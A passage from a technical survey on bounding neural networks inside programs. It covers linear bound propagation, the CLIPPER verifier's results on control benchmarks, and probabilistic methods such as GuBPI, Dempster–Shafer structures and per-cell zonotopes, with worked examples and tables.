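where hᵢ(X) is the value of node i. At the start, the output node has coefficient 1 and all others have 0. Processing a node replaces its term with a linear bound in that node's own inputs and adds the new coefficients to those already there. When only input nodes have nonzero coefficients, the lower bound is complete. The upper bound works the same way.

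The algorithm processes a node only after it has processed every node that uses its value. In the earlier example with a := y + x and e := a − d, the two coefficients of y therefore cancel, which gives e its exact range [−2, 2]. If the algorithm instead replaced y by its bounds separately for each coefficient, the range would be [−2, 3] with DeepPoly's default lower slope of 0.

Xu and colleagues compare the modes on a small network with two inputs and two hidden layers. Intervals bound its output by [−56, 32]. Forward mode gives [−56, 24.3], and backward mode, with the same ReLU relaxations, gives [−42, 24.3].

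A backward pass takes about as long as computing one gradient for each output. As with DeepPoly, most of the computation goes into finding the numeric ranges that the relaxations need. A common compromise is to compute these ranges with plain interval arithmetic and run a backward pass only for the final node. This preserves the links between the network's inputs and outputs in the final bound, but the relaxations may be looser than necessary.

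Adding the arithmetic applied to a network's outputs to the graph can make the analysis tighter and faster. Xu and colleagues show this by adding a classifier's loss, the formula that turns its scores into a single measure of error, as the final node. Earlier methods bounded the margin between the correct class and each other class separately, then inserted those bounds into the formula. Xu and colleagues prove that, with the same ranges for the margins, their bound is never looser. Their method also takes one backward pass instead of one for each class, which let them train on a dataset with 200 classes in about three to five times the usual training time.

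### Operations that are not part of a network

For each type of node, the analysis needs a lower and an upper linear function that hold over the box of the node's possible inputs. For linear operations the function itself serves as both. For a sine, Li and colleagues use tangents and a line between the endpoints, depending on where the curve bends. A product of two variables has two standard lower bounds and two standard upper bounds, known as the McCormick envelopes. For x in [−1, 1] and y in [0, 1] they are

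x·y ≥ −y, x·y ≥ x + y − 1, x·y ≤ y and x·y ≤ x − y + 1.

Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a sound lower bound. For p := x·y in the running program, weights of 3/4 and 1/4 give p ≥ x/4 − y/2 − 1/4. Substituting y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 cancels x and leaves p ≥ −1/2. The upper bound p ≤ y gives p ≤ 1, so p lies in [−1/2, 1]. The sharper zonotope rule gave the same range, while intervals gave [−1, 1].

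Relaxing a multiplication can still lose a link that the graph contains. In the controller example, the velocity x lies in [−1, 1] and the force is u = −x. The McCormick upper bounds on the power u·x are u − x + 1 and x − u + 1, which equal 1 − 2x and 1 + 2x when u = −x. No weighted average of these has a maximum below 1, so the analysis cannot prove that the power is never positive. The bounds are loose because they must hold for every (x, u) in the square [−1, 1]², including (1, 1), which the program never produces. If the program computes −x² with a squaring node, the relaxation has only one input and gives the exact upper bound of 0. Splitting x at 0 also works, because on each half one of the McCormick bounds becomes u·x ≤ 0.

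Verifiers therefore combine linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each case separately until all are proved. For a ReLU, 0 is the only sensible place to split. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends this to other operations with a method called GenBaB. For many possible input ranges, GenBaB computes in advance the split that leaves the least area between the linear bounds, and stores it in a table. It splits the value of a node rather than a single operation, so one split can tighten the bounds on every operation that uses that value. On one network with sine activations, this raised the share of proved properties from 4% to 60%.

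Shi and colleagues also verify graphs in which a neural network's outputs are inputs to the equations of an electrical grid. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes a similar combination for graphs that contain quadratic power-flow equations, with plain bound propagation during training and splitting for the final proof.

A condition on a program may also use the same state twice. To prove that a controlled system settles, engineers often look for a function V that falls at every step, which means bounding V(x) − V(next(x)). If V(x) = x² and the feedback loop halves x at each step, the difference is 3x²/4, which is never negative. But bounding the two terms separately for |x| ≤ 1 gives [0, 1] − [0, 1/4] = [−1/4, 1], which includes negative values. Li and colleagues put V, the network and the physical equations into one graph for this reason.

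### RAIL: physical equations as nodes

Akinwande and colleagues apply this approach to complete control loops. In their equation for the next state, the term F(x) describes the physics and often combines several variables. In the unicycle model, for instance, one component is speed times the cosine of the heading. LiRPA could treat the cosine and the product as separate nodes and relax each one, but Akinwande and colleagues enclose the whole expression at once.

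They start from a polyhedral enclosure, which stores a lower and an upper value at each point of a grid and interpolates between them. Earlier tools turn such enclosures into mixed-integer linear programs, optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) write in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that such combinatorial methods are more precise than propagation but need much more computation.

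To make an enclosure usable in LiRPA, a procedure called BART replaces it with one linear function below and one above. Let L(p) and U(p) be the stored values at grid point p. For any chosen slopes a and a′, the bounds are a·x + b and a′·x + b′, where

b = the minimum over all p of L(p) − a·p, and
b′ = the maximum over all p of U(p) − a′·p.

These bounds are sound for every choice of slopes, so the analysis can tune the slopes, as it does for a ReLU. The RAIL interface adds the resulting bounds to the LiRPA graph as nodes.

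For x² on [−1, 1] with grid points −1, 0 and 1, the upper values are 1, 0 and 1, and the lower values are 3/4, −1/4 and 3/4. With both slopes equal to 0, BART gives −1/4 ≤ x² ≤ 1. If we split the range at 0 and use slope 1 on the right half, BART gives x − 1/4 ≤ x² ≤ x there, which is as tight as the original enclosure.

Other options can be more precise than the single enclosure. On the unicycle problem, Akinwande and colleagues compared it with two versions that break the expression into simple operations, using 50 rounds of slope tuning each and no splitting. Both alternatives gave reachable sets about 3.3 times smaller in volume after 15 steps, but took about 88 seconds instead of 12. BART's advantage is speed, and the algorithm uses the time it saves for splitting.

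### CLIPPER: splitting states in the middle of a run

The complete graph contains one copy of the network and one copy of the physical equations for each time step. Its inputs are the initial state and one disturbance per step. CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound algorithm, repeatedly takes a subproblem, bounds it, and then proves it, finds a counterexample or splits it in two.

CLIPPER can split a network unit, for example at 0 for a ReLU, or a state variable at any time step. Splitting an initial state is ordinary input splitting, but splitting a later state has no counterpart in the verification of an isolated network. If CLIPPER splits the vehicle's heading at step 15, it can tighten the equations and the network call at that step without working out which initial states lead to each half. If the splitting value falls between two grid lines, the two subproblems overlap slightly, which adds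 computation but remains sound.

CLIPPER splits the node to which the final bound is most sensitive, as measured by the gradient. Akinwande and colleagues compared allowing splits at any step with splitting only the initial states, stopping after 96 subproblems. Allowing splits at any step reduced the volume of the final set from 7.39 to 5.40 millionths on the unicycle problem, and from 0.453 to 0.271 millionths on a problem about controlling a rigid body's attitude, but took 15% to 25% longer.

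### Concrete and symbolic reachability

CLIPPER can compute the reachable states in two ways. The first, concrete reachability, encloses the states after each step in a box and starts the next step from that box. Within a step, the network and the physical equations share one graph, so the analysis keeps the link between the state and the network's output. In the feedback loop x := x + u/2, with u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) and x in [−1, 1], linear bounds with the best slopes give x/4 − 1/4 ≤ next(x) ≤ x/4 + 1/4. The new box is [−1/2, 1/2], which is exact, whereas separate intervals for x and u gave [−3/2, 3/2].

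However, enclosing the state in a box after each step discards all relations between state variables and between time steps, which brings back the wrapping effect seen with the rotating square.

In symbolic reachability, the bounds on a later state are linear functions of the initial state and all disturbances so far. For the rotating square, the analysis multiplies the rotations before it computes any range, so the set does not grow. Each disturbance is also represented by the same variable everywhere it appears. If a gust at step 3 changes both the speed and the heading, the bounds at later steps can account for the two changes having the same cause.

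The symbolic method still depends on boxes, because the relaxations need numeric ranges. CLIPPER gets these ranges from a concrete pass over the whole run. If that pass is loose, some of its error carries over into the symbolic bounds. For example, if it bounds the input of a ReLU by [−2, 2] when the true range is [−1, 1], the upper line becomes 0.5v + 1 instead of 0.5v + 0.5. In the running program, this would raise the upper bound on d from 1 to 1.5, even though y and x remain linked.

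When CLIPPER splits a later state, it must also repeat the concrete pass from each half, because each half's tighter relaxations hold only for runs that pass through it. CLIPPER uses concrete reachability by default and switches to the symbolic method for steps where a proof fails.

### Results on twelve control problems

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 12 neural-control problems of the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition. They converted the physical models to discrete time steps and ran five other tools on the same equations. CORA represents states and network values as polynomial zonotopes. The tool immrax uses interval methods for the physical system and CROWN for the network, while CROWN-Reach uses Taylor models for the physical system and LiRPA for the network. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify use mixed-integer programs.

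| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | × | 12.0 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | × | 562 |
| TORA 2* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – |
| TORA 3* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | × | × | 3,941 |
| Single pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
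| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | × | 61.1 | × | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | × | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | × | × | × | × | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | × | × | × | × | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | × | × | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | × | × | – |

Times are in seconds. A cross means the tool failed or its bounds were too loose, and a dash means the tool does not support the problem. An asterisk marks a requirement that is false in the discrete-time model, so the times in those rows are for computing the reachable sets.

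CLIPPER solved 10 problems, CORA 8, immrax 7, and each of the others 4. OVERTVerify solved the same four as OvertPoly. Four of CLIPPER's 10 results are sets for requirements that do not hold. If only proofs are counted, CLIPPER solved 6 problems, CORA 5 and immrax 3, so CLIPPER leads CORA by one problem.

CLIPPER was the fastest tool on six of the ten problems it solved. Its lead was largest over the mixed-integer tools. On TORA 1, CLIPPER took 0.7 seconds, OvertPoly 562 and OVERTVerify 984. But CORA was about six times faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle, 14 times faster on Navigation 2 and three times faster on Navigation 1.

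CORA also produced the smallest final set on six problems, compared with two for CLIPPER and one each for immrax and CROWN-Reach. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the boxes that CLIPPER reports after each step. On the unicycle and navigation problems, the set of states turns with the vehicle, so a box has to grow, whereas a zonotope can rotate. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more, which takes time. On Navigation 1, it ended with a smaller set than CORA but took 865 seconds. CORA failed on the airplane and attitude problems, which have 12 and 6 state variables. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that its representation requires too much computation as the state and the network grow.

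These explanations are plausible, but the comparison does not isolate them, because the tools also differ in how they represent sets, relax the network and split, and in how much they use graphics processors. Akinwande and colleagues reduced some other differences by checking every setting against the tools' own competition scripts and rerunning CORA after finding that one of its settings had inflated its volumes. They also had to modify CROWN-Reach's source code because it had no discrete-time mode, and to run CORA on cruise control at a lower precision than its script specifies because the specified value made it crash.

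Like CLIPPER, CROWN-Reach uses LiRPA for the network, but it analyses the physical system separately. It solved 4 problems, compared with CLIPPER's 10. This is consistent with one shared graph being helpful, but the two tools also treat the physical equations differently.

The benchmarks are a weaker test of how the analysis handles the network's own nonlinearity. CLIPPER never split a network unit on any of the 12 problems, because splitting states always had a larger estimated gain. On the unicycle, only 7 of the network's 500 units were unstable in the first pass. When almost every unit is stable, the network is nearly linear on the set, and linear bounds preserve the link between its output and the state with little loss. A program with larger input sets would be a harder test.

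The result for TORA 1 does not match its listed parameters, which are steps of length 1 and a requirement that every state variable stay within [−2, 2]. With steps of length 1, the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ would follow x₁ := x₁ + x₂ and x₂ := x₂ − x₁ + 0.1·sin(x₃), where x₃ is the angle of the rotating weight. From any listed starting state, the position would be below −2.3 after three steps, whatever the controller does. Five tools nevertheless report a proof, so the experiments probably used shorter steps. The results of Trapiello and colleagues on TORA also depended on the step length.

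Another experiment is closer to a probabilistic program. A car must brake before it reaches an obstacle, and its controller works from camera images. A generator network produces each image from the distance and four hidden numbers, which can change at every step within ±0.01. Earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and combined up to three control steps into one network, but left 3,868 cells undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these safe, using 120 hours on a graphics processor for its image experiments. In symbolic mode, it gives the hidden numbers of each step their own symbols and uses no boxes between steps. The 1,116 cells include some that it settled by simple arithmetic on the stopping distance, without analysing the network, so the total does not measure how much the symbolic bounds contributed.

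### One graph with intervals on its edges

A shared graph can also be combined with the simplest domain. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) studies systems in which neural networks estimate the probabilities of simple facts and a logical formula combines them. In its driving example, one network estimates whether an image shows a red light or a car ahead, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The formula requires the vehicle to brake if either hazard is present, and to take exactly one of the two actions.

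To find the probability that the formula holds, the system adds up the probabilities of all the cases that satisfy it. A compiler turns this sum into an arithmetic circuit made of additions, subtractions and multiplications. For the driving rules, the circuit computes

P = brake + accelerate·(1 − red light)·(1 − car ahead),

where each name stands for the probability from a network. Manginas and colleagues attach the circuit to the networks, export everything as one graph, and bound P for all small changes to the image. They use the library auto_LiRPA, which offers linear bounds in forward and backward mode, but they choose its interval method.

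They present the single graph as a way to bound the final output without first bounding the networks' outputs. With intervals, though, every node gets numeric bounds, including the networks' outputs, so the circuit receives the same box that it would get from a separate network analyser.

With the driving rules, this can make the bounds too loose. The action network's two probabilities always add up to 1. If the image certainly shows no red light and no car, P is brake + accelerate, which is exactly 1. Suppose small changes to the image let the braking probability vary over [0.6, 0.9] and the accelerating probability over [0.1, 0.4]. Intervals then give P the range [0.7, 1.3], which includes impossible probabilities above 1. Solving the circuit exactly over the box gives the same range, because the box allows both probabilities to be high at once.

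Manginas and colleagues compare their method with a hybrid that uses such a solver. The hybrid also uses intervals for the network, then passes the box of outputs to the optimiser Gurobi, which finds the circuit's true minimum and maximum over that box. This removes the error from repeated uses of one probability in the circuit, but it cannot restore links between the network's outputs, or between the outputs and the image.

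The test task is to add handwritten digits. A network reads each digit, and the circuit computes the probability of every possible sum. More digits make the circuit larger while the network stays the same. With changes of up to 0.001 in each pixel, the average bounds on the probability of the correct sum were:

| Digits | Intervals throughout | Exact solver over the box | Proved robust, intervals | Proved robust, solver |
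|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871 to 0.982 | 0.871 to 0.981 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815 to 0.974 | 0.815 to 0.972 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 0.763 to 0.965 | 0.764 to 0.962 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716 to 0.958 | 0.731 to 0.928 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

With up to four digits, the solver and the interval method give almost the same bounds. With five, the interval bounds are about 23% wider. The solver's running time grows exponentially, since in the worst case it has to check every combination of upper and lower bounds. With changes of up to 0.01, it verified nothing for five or six digits within 72 hours, even with up to 1,024 threads available. The interval method finished every experiment on one thread. Marabou, an exact network verifier, took 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone.

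For this task, then, intervals lose little precision inside the circuit. The experiment does not measure how much precision the box loses, because both methods start from the same box. Running the same graph with linear bounds would show this loss, and Manginas and colleagues name tighter symbolic propagation as future work.

They also apply the interval method to real driving images, with two six-layer networks and the driving rules as the circuit. It takes about 0.09 seconds per image and proves 82.6% of the test images robust to changes of 0.0001 per pixel, but only 6.2% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. The circuit is tiny, and the exact solver gave nearly identical results, so most of the error must arise before the circuit.

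Xu and colleagues varied the domain while keeping the graph fixed, though for networks without a program around them. They took classifiers that judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, and tried to prove that replacing one word with a synonym never changes the answer. For an ordinarily trained Transformer, they proved this for 0.6% of test sentences with intervals, 60.6% with forward linear bounds, and 65.0% with forward bounds followed by a backward pass. For an LSTM, another type of network, they proved it for 0.6% of sentences with intervals and for none with either linear method.

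The gap almost disappears when training takes the bounds into account. Transformers trained to be provable with intervals reached 76.9%, and those trained with a mix of intervals and backward linear bounds reached 77.3%. So if a program's developers can train its network using interval bounds, intervals may be good enough for the network itself, though they still lose the link between its inputs and outputs.

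## From ranges to probabilities

A bound on d that still contains x divides the inputs into those for which the event must occur, those for which it cannot occur, and those that the bound leaves open. The distribution of x then gives each group a probability. Suppose an analysis has shown that L(x) ≤ d ≤ U(x) for every x in [−1, 1]. Every run with L(x) > 3/4 triggers the event d > 3/4, and no run with U(x) ≤ 3/4 can trigger it, so

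P(L(x) > 3/4) ≤ P(d > 3/4) ≤ P(U(x) > 3/4).

The true probability is 1/8. The enclosures from the earlier sections give these bounds:

| Enclosure | Bounds on d | Event certain | Event possible | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals for y and x | −1 to 2 | never | always | [0, 1] |
| Interval for y, x kept as a variable | −x to 1 − x | x < −3/4 | x < 1/4 | [1/8, 5/8] |
| Zonotope | −x/2 to 1/2 − x/2 | never | x < −1/2 | [0, 1/4] |
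| Linear bounds with y ≥ 0 | −x to 1/2 − x/2 | x < −3/4 | x < −1/2 | [1/8, 1/4] |

The first two rows use the same interval for y and differ only in the program's last line, where the first subtracts the range of x and the second subtracts x itself. Replacing x with [−1, 1] removes the only quantity whose distribution we know, so we can no longer determine how often each value of d occurs.

The upper bound of 1/4 is twice the true probability, and the same factor holds for any threshold t between 0 and 1. The zonotope and the linear bounds allow d > t whenever x < 1 − 2t, which has probability 1 − t, while the true probability of d > t is (1 − t)/2.

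With several inputs, the certain and possible sets are regions whose volume the analysis has to compute. Take the two-unit layer from the first section, with x₁ uniform on [0, 1], x₂ uniform on [2, 3] and output o := v − 2w, and consider the event o < 3. Its exact probability is 4/9. The linear bounds on w, with 0 as the lower one, give

x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 ≤ o ≤ 2x₁ + x₂.

The event is certain where 2x₁ + x₂ < 3, a triangle with area 1/4, and possible where x₁ + 2x₂ < 6, which covers 3/4 of the square. The other lower line of the ReLU, w ≥ x₁ − x₂ + 2, gives o ≤ 3x₂ − 4, so the event is certain for every x₂ below 7/3. The triangle and this strip together have area 4/9, which makes the lower bound exact. Keeping both lines helps here because the event is certain for different inputs under each.

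### GuBPI: bounding whole programs

*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) applies the same idea to programs with branches, recursion and observed data. In the paper's language, every draw is uniform on [0, 1], and other distributions come from transforming such a draw. The running example would draw α and set x := 2α − 1.

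The tool GuBPI runs a program on interval traces, which list one interval for each random draw, and uses interval arithmetic to compute an interval for the result. A trace's probability is the product of its interval widths. Given a set of traces that covers all possible draws without overlap, the lower bound is the total probability of the traces whose result interval lies entirely inside the target set. The upper bound is the total probability of those whose result interval overlaps the target set.

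If ReLU is a basic operation of the language, cutting α into equal intervals gives these bounds for the running program:

| Number of interval traces | P(d > 3/4) | P(d < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | [0, 0.25] | [0, 0.5] |
| 10 | [0.1, 0.2] | [0, 0.5] |
| 100 | [0.12, 0.13] | [0, 0.5] |
| True value | 0.125 | 0 |

The bounds in the middle column converge to the true values, but those in the last column never improve because, as with input splitting, every trace with positive x gives d an interval that extends below 0. Beutner and colleagues prove that their bounds converge if the program terminates with probability 1, its basic operations satisfy mild conditions, and it uses each draw at most once in each branch condition, in each weight and in the result. Their example of a program that violates the last condition branches on s − s. The running example violates it too, because its result uses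 x both inside and outside the network.

When expressions are linear in the draws, GuBPI avoids the problem by executing the program symbolically. It keeps each draw as a named variable and follows both arms of every branch. On each path, values have the form w·α + [a, b], a weighted sum of the draws plus an interval. The certain and possible sets are then polytopes, and GuBPI computes their volumes. It needs to split only the weights that come from observations, and Beutner and colleagues find that this method usually works better than splitting every draw.

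The language has no special statement for a network call, but a network could enter the analysis in several ways. The results for the running program would be:

| Treatment of the network | P(d > 3/4) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One basic operation with an interval rule, 100 traces | [0.12, 0.13] | the number of traces grows exponentially with the number of draws |
| One if statement per unit | exactly 1/8 | up to 2^k paths for k unstable units |
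| A constant interval, y in [0, 1] | [1/8, 5/8] | loses the link between y and x |
| A linear function plus an interval, y in x/2 + [0, 1/2] | [0, 1/4] | requires the coefficients from the network analyser |

GuBPI already uses the third treatment for deep recursion. Beyond a set depth, it replaces a recursive function with one that ignores its argument and returns an interval. A network analyser that returned only a range would fit into the tool in the same way.

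The fourth treatment would need little new machinery, since the zonotope's enclosure already has the form GuBPI uses. Substituting x = 2α − 1 gives d in −α + [1/2, 1], so the event is possible only for α < 1/4. The last two treatments are both sound, so we can intersect their results and get [1/8, 1/4], the same as with the linear bounds.

The if statements would work only for small networks. Beutner and colleagues report that GuBPI cannot handle some ordinary benchmarks because their many conditionals produce too many paths, and that it struggles with programs that make many random draws.

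### Bounds after an observation

Probabilistic programs often condition on data, which gives each run a weight for how well it fits the data. GuBPI bounds this weight along with the result. It multiplies each trace's probability by the smallest possible weight for the lower bound and the largest for the upper bound. Dividing by the total weight of all runs then turns these bounds into bounds on probabilities given the data.

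Suppose the running program also observes that y ≤ 1/2 and discards all other runs. This keeps the runs with x ≤ 1/2, so the probability of d > 3/4 rises to (1/8)/(3/4) = 1/6. An analysis with the bounds y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 finds that

- runs that satisfy the observation and trigger the event have a probability between 1/8 and 1/4
- runs that satisfy the observation without triggering the event have a probability between 1/4 and 5/8.

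The conditional probability is therefore at least (1/8)/(1/8 + 5/8) = 1/6 and at most (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2. The upper bound was twice the true probability before the observation and is now three times the true probability, because the loose bound on y affects both the event and the condition.

Even loose bounds can expose errors in methods without guarantees. In the main example of Beutner and colleagues, a lost pedestrian walks randomly until reaching home, and the program infers the starting point from the distance walked. Two standard sampling methods gave clearly different answers. GuBPI's bounds ruled out the answer from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and were consistent with the other answer. On three benchmark queries, GuBPI's bounds also contradicted those of an earlier analysis tool, and a simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI.

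### An error symbol is not independent noise

The zonotope gives the upper bound 1/4 because it allows the error symbol η to take any value in [−1, 1] for each x. It is tempting to tighten this bound by giving η a distribution, as we did for x. In the running program, we can calculate that distribution exactly. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, the equation y = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25η gives

η = 2|x| − 1.

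If x is uniform on [−1, 1], so is η. The two are also uncorrelated, for the same reason that x and |x| are. An analyst who sampled both and checked their correlation might conclude that η is independent noise.

Under that assumption, the event d > 3/4 becomes −2x + η > 2 for a point (x, η) chosen uniformly from a square of area 4. The points that satisfy this form a triangle with area 1/4, so the calculated probability is 1/16. This is half the true value, so using it as an upper bound would be unsound. The calculation is wrong because x determines η. When x is near −1, η is near 1, so both terms raise d in the same runs.

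The independent model gives d the correct mean, 1/4, and the correct variance, 5/48, so checking those would not reveal the mistake. The model understates the probabilities in the tail, by a larger factor for rarer events. For t between 1/2 and 1, it gives P(d > t) = (1 − t)², but the true probability is (1 − t)/2. At t = 0.99 the model gives 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 200, which is too low by a factor of 50.

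In *Modeling correlation and dependence among intervals*, Ferson and Kreinovich use the term "nondependence" for intervals whose values may occur in any combination. The zonotope assumes only this about x and η, so its bound of 1/4 remains sound.

### Bounds for any dependence

Fréchet bounds use the distribution of each quantity and assume nothing about how they are related. For any events A and B,

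max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)),

and P(A or B) is at most P(A) + P(B). To apply this to a sum, note that S + T can exceed t only if S exceeds s or T exceeds t − s, for any choice of s. Therefore

P(S + T > t) ≤ P(S > s) + P(T > t − s).

In the running program, d is the sum of S = −0.5x and T = 0.25 + 0.25η. Choosing s = 1/4 gives P(S > 1/4) = 1/4 and P(T > 1/2) = 0, so the upper bound is 1/4. No other choice of s gives a smaller bound, and some joint distributions of two uniform variables reach 1/4. Knowing the exact distribution of η therefore doesn't help here without information about how η depends on x.

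The bound would be lower if large errors were rare. The event can occur only when η is positive, since d is at most 3/4 when η ≤ 0. If η were positive in only 1% of runs, the bound would fall to 0.01, whatever the dependence.

A computer needs a finite description of such distributions. A p-box, short for probability box, consists of a lower and an upper limit on the cumulative distribution P(X ≤ t) for every t. The linear bounds with y ≥ 0, for example, give the p-box

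t ≤ P(d ≤ t) ≤ (1 + t)/2 for t between 0 and 1,

whose upper edge is the exact distribution.

A Dempster–Shafer structure is a finite list of intervals, called focal elements, with weights that add up to 1. It describes a variable whose value falls in each interval with the given probability and may lie anywhere inside it. The probability of a set S is at least the total weight of the focal elements inside S, and at most the total weight of those that overlap S. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) is the standard account of both.

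To add two variables, an analysis uses interval arithmetic to add each focal element of one to each focal element of the other. If the variables are independent, each pair's weight is the product of the two elements' weights. When their dependence is unknown, *A generalization of p-boxes to affine arithmetic* (Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues, 2011) uses a linear program whose unknowns are the weights of the pairs. The weights of all pairs that share a focal element must add up to that element's known weight, and the program finds the largest or smallest total weight that the target set can receive.

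If S and T are each split into two equally likely halves, only the pair of upper halves can produce a sum above 3/4. That pair has probability 1/4 if S and T are independent, but its probability can be as high as 1/2 if their dependence is unknown. With four intervals for each variable, the linear program gives a bound of 1/4, the best possible without information about the dependence.

Applying this arithmetic directly to y and x loses the link between them. Even if the exact distributions of both are known, leaving their dependence unknown bounds the probability that d > 3/4 only to [1/8, 5/8]. Using an interval for y and keeping x as a variable gives the same bounds.

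### Probabilistic affine forms

Bouissou and colleagues combine affine forms with Dempster–Shafer structures to keep more of the dependence. A probabilistic affine form is

a₀ + a₁ε₁ + ... + aₙεₙ + b₁η₁ + ... + bₘηₘ,

in which every symbol has its own Dempster–Shafer structure. The ε symbols come from random inputs and are independent of each other. The η symbols come from nonlinear operations, and their dependence on all other symbols is unknown. The analysis does the program's linear arithmetic on the coefficients, so shared symbols cancel as usual. It combines the distributions only at the end, using the rule for independent variables on the ε terms and the rule for unknown dependence on the η terms.

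One of the tests, which resembles the last line of the running program, computes xy − x with x uniform on [2, 3] and y uniform on [0.5, 1.5]. With the finest input division tested, the focal elements of the result had an average width of 0.50, compared with 1.11 for plain Dempster–Shafer arithmetic. The difference was far larger for a digital filter that feeds its output back into its input. After 20 steps, the average width was 0.5 with affine forms and about 18 million without them. The filter is linear and creates no η symbols, so it is close to the best case for the method.

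*Uncertainty Propagation using Probabilistic Affine Forms and Concentration of Measure Inequalities* (Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues, 2016) replaces the two classes of symbols with a graph. When a nonlinear operation creates a symbol, the method adds edges from it to the symbols it depends on. The method treats two symbols as independent only if they have no common source, and otherwise allows for any dependence between them. A network analyser could use the same kind of graph by adding edges from each ReLU error symbol to the inputs it depends on. In the running example, the edge from η to x would rule out the incorrect calculation that gave 1/16.

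The 2016 method also avoids dividing inputs into cells, which is impractical for programs with thousands of draws. It uses concentration inequalities, which bound how often a sum of many random terms strays far from its mean. For independent terms with variances σᵢ² and deviations of at most M from their means, Bernstein's inequality is

P(sum − mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2Σσᵢ² + (2/3)Mt)).

The main example is a robot arm that makes 1,000 moves with small random errors in distance and angle. Its final position has an affine form with about 6,900 symbols, which the method groups into about 3,000 independent clusters. Allowing every combination of errors gives the range [210.5, 324.3], and the aim is to bound the probability that the position reaches 272. It never did in 100,000 simulations. The mean is at most 268.9, so t is 3.1, and Bernstein's inequality gives a probability of at most 6.2 ×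 10⁻⁷. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the ranges of the clusters but not their variances, gives a much weaker bound of about 0.32.

Networks are a harder case for these inequalities because every unit receives the same inputs, so the error symbols from one call usually form a single cluster. A feedback loop then links the clusters of successive calls. Bouissou and colleagues have the same problem in a model of tumour growth that contains no network. All 200 symbols depend on each other, and their best bound on the probability that the tumour exceeds a given size is 0.405. The inequalities should help more when a program calls a network many times on independent inputs and adds up the results.

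The method also handles only straight-line programs, which do not branch on random values. Dividing the inputs into cells can be much more precise when there are few inputs. For a polynomial in two random variables, an earlier tool that did this bounded one probability by 0.05 in nearly 100 seconds, while the concentration method gave a bound of 0.5 in about 0.01 seconds.

Polynomials can reduce the part of the result that depends on error symbols. Sankaranarayanan, Chou and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Uncertainties in Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems using Polynomial Forms*, use them to follow the distribution of a system's state over time. For the running program, the quadratic ReLU rule from the section on zonotopes gives

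x²/2 − x/2 ≤ d ≤ x²/2 − x/2 + 1/8.

The event is then certain for x below about −0.823 and possible for x below about −0.725, so its probability lies in [0.088, 0.138]. The upper bound is only 10% above the true probability. But with many inputs, the sets where the event is certain or possible have curved boundaries, and their volumes are harder to compute.

### One zonotope per input cell

A single zonotope has to cover the ReLU over the whole input range, so its error term stays the same however precisely we describe the input's distribution. In the running program, the upper bound remains 1/4. *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, by Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, presents a 2024 method that removes this limit by using zonotopes as the focal elements.

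The method starts with a Dempster–Shafer structure for each network input. For independent inputs, it builds one small zonotope for every combination of focal elements and gives it the product of their weights. It then analyses the network separately on each zonotope. Because each zonotope is small, many units are stable on it and the others have smaller error terms. The lower bound on a property's probability is the total weight of the zonotopes on which the property certainly holds, and the upper bound is the total weight of those on which it may hold.

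Goubault and colleagues use a small network to compare it with plain Dempster–Shafer structures and with a single probabilistic zonotope. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are uniform on [−2, 2] and [−1, 1], and the output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The event is an output of at least 2, which happens exactly when x₁ ≥ 1, so its probability is 1/4. The table also includes a version with copulas, explained below.

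| Focal elements per input | Plain structures | One probabilistic zonotope | One zonotope per cell | Structures with a copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] |
| 10 | [0, 0.7] | [0, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.3] | [0.2, 0.35] |
| 100 | [0.05, 0.52] | [0, 0.76] | [0.25, 0.26] | [0.23, 0.27] |
| 1,000 | [0.062, 0.502] | [0, 0.751] | [0.25, 0.251] | [0.248, 0.252] |

Only the values in the last two columns converge to 1/4. Plain structures lose the dependence between the two hidden units, and finer inputs cannot restore it. The single zonotope keeps that dependence, but its two large error terms remain.

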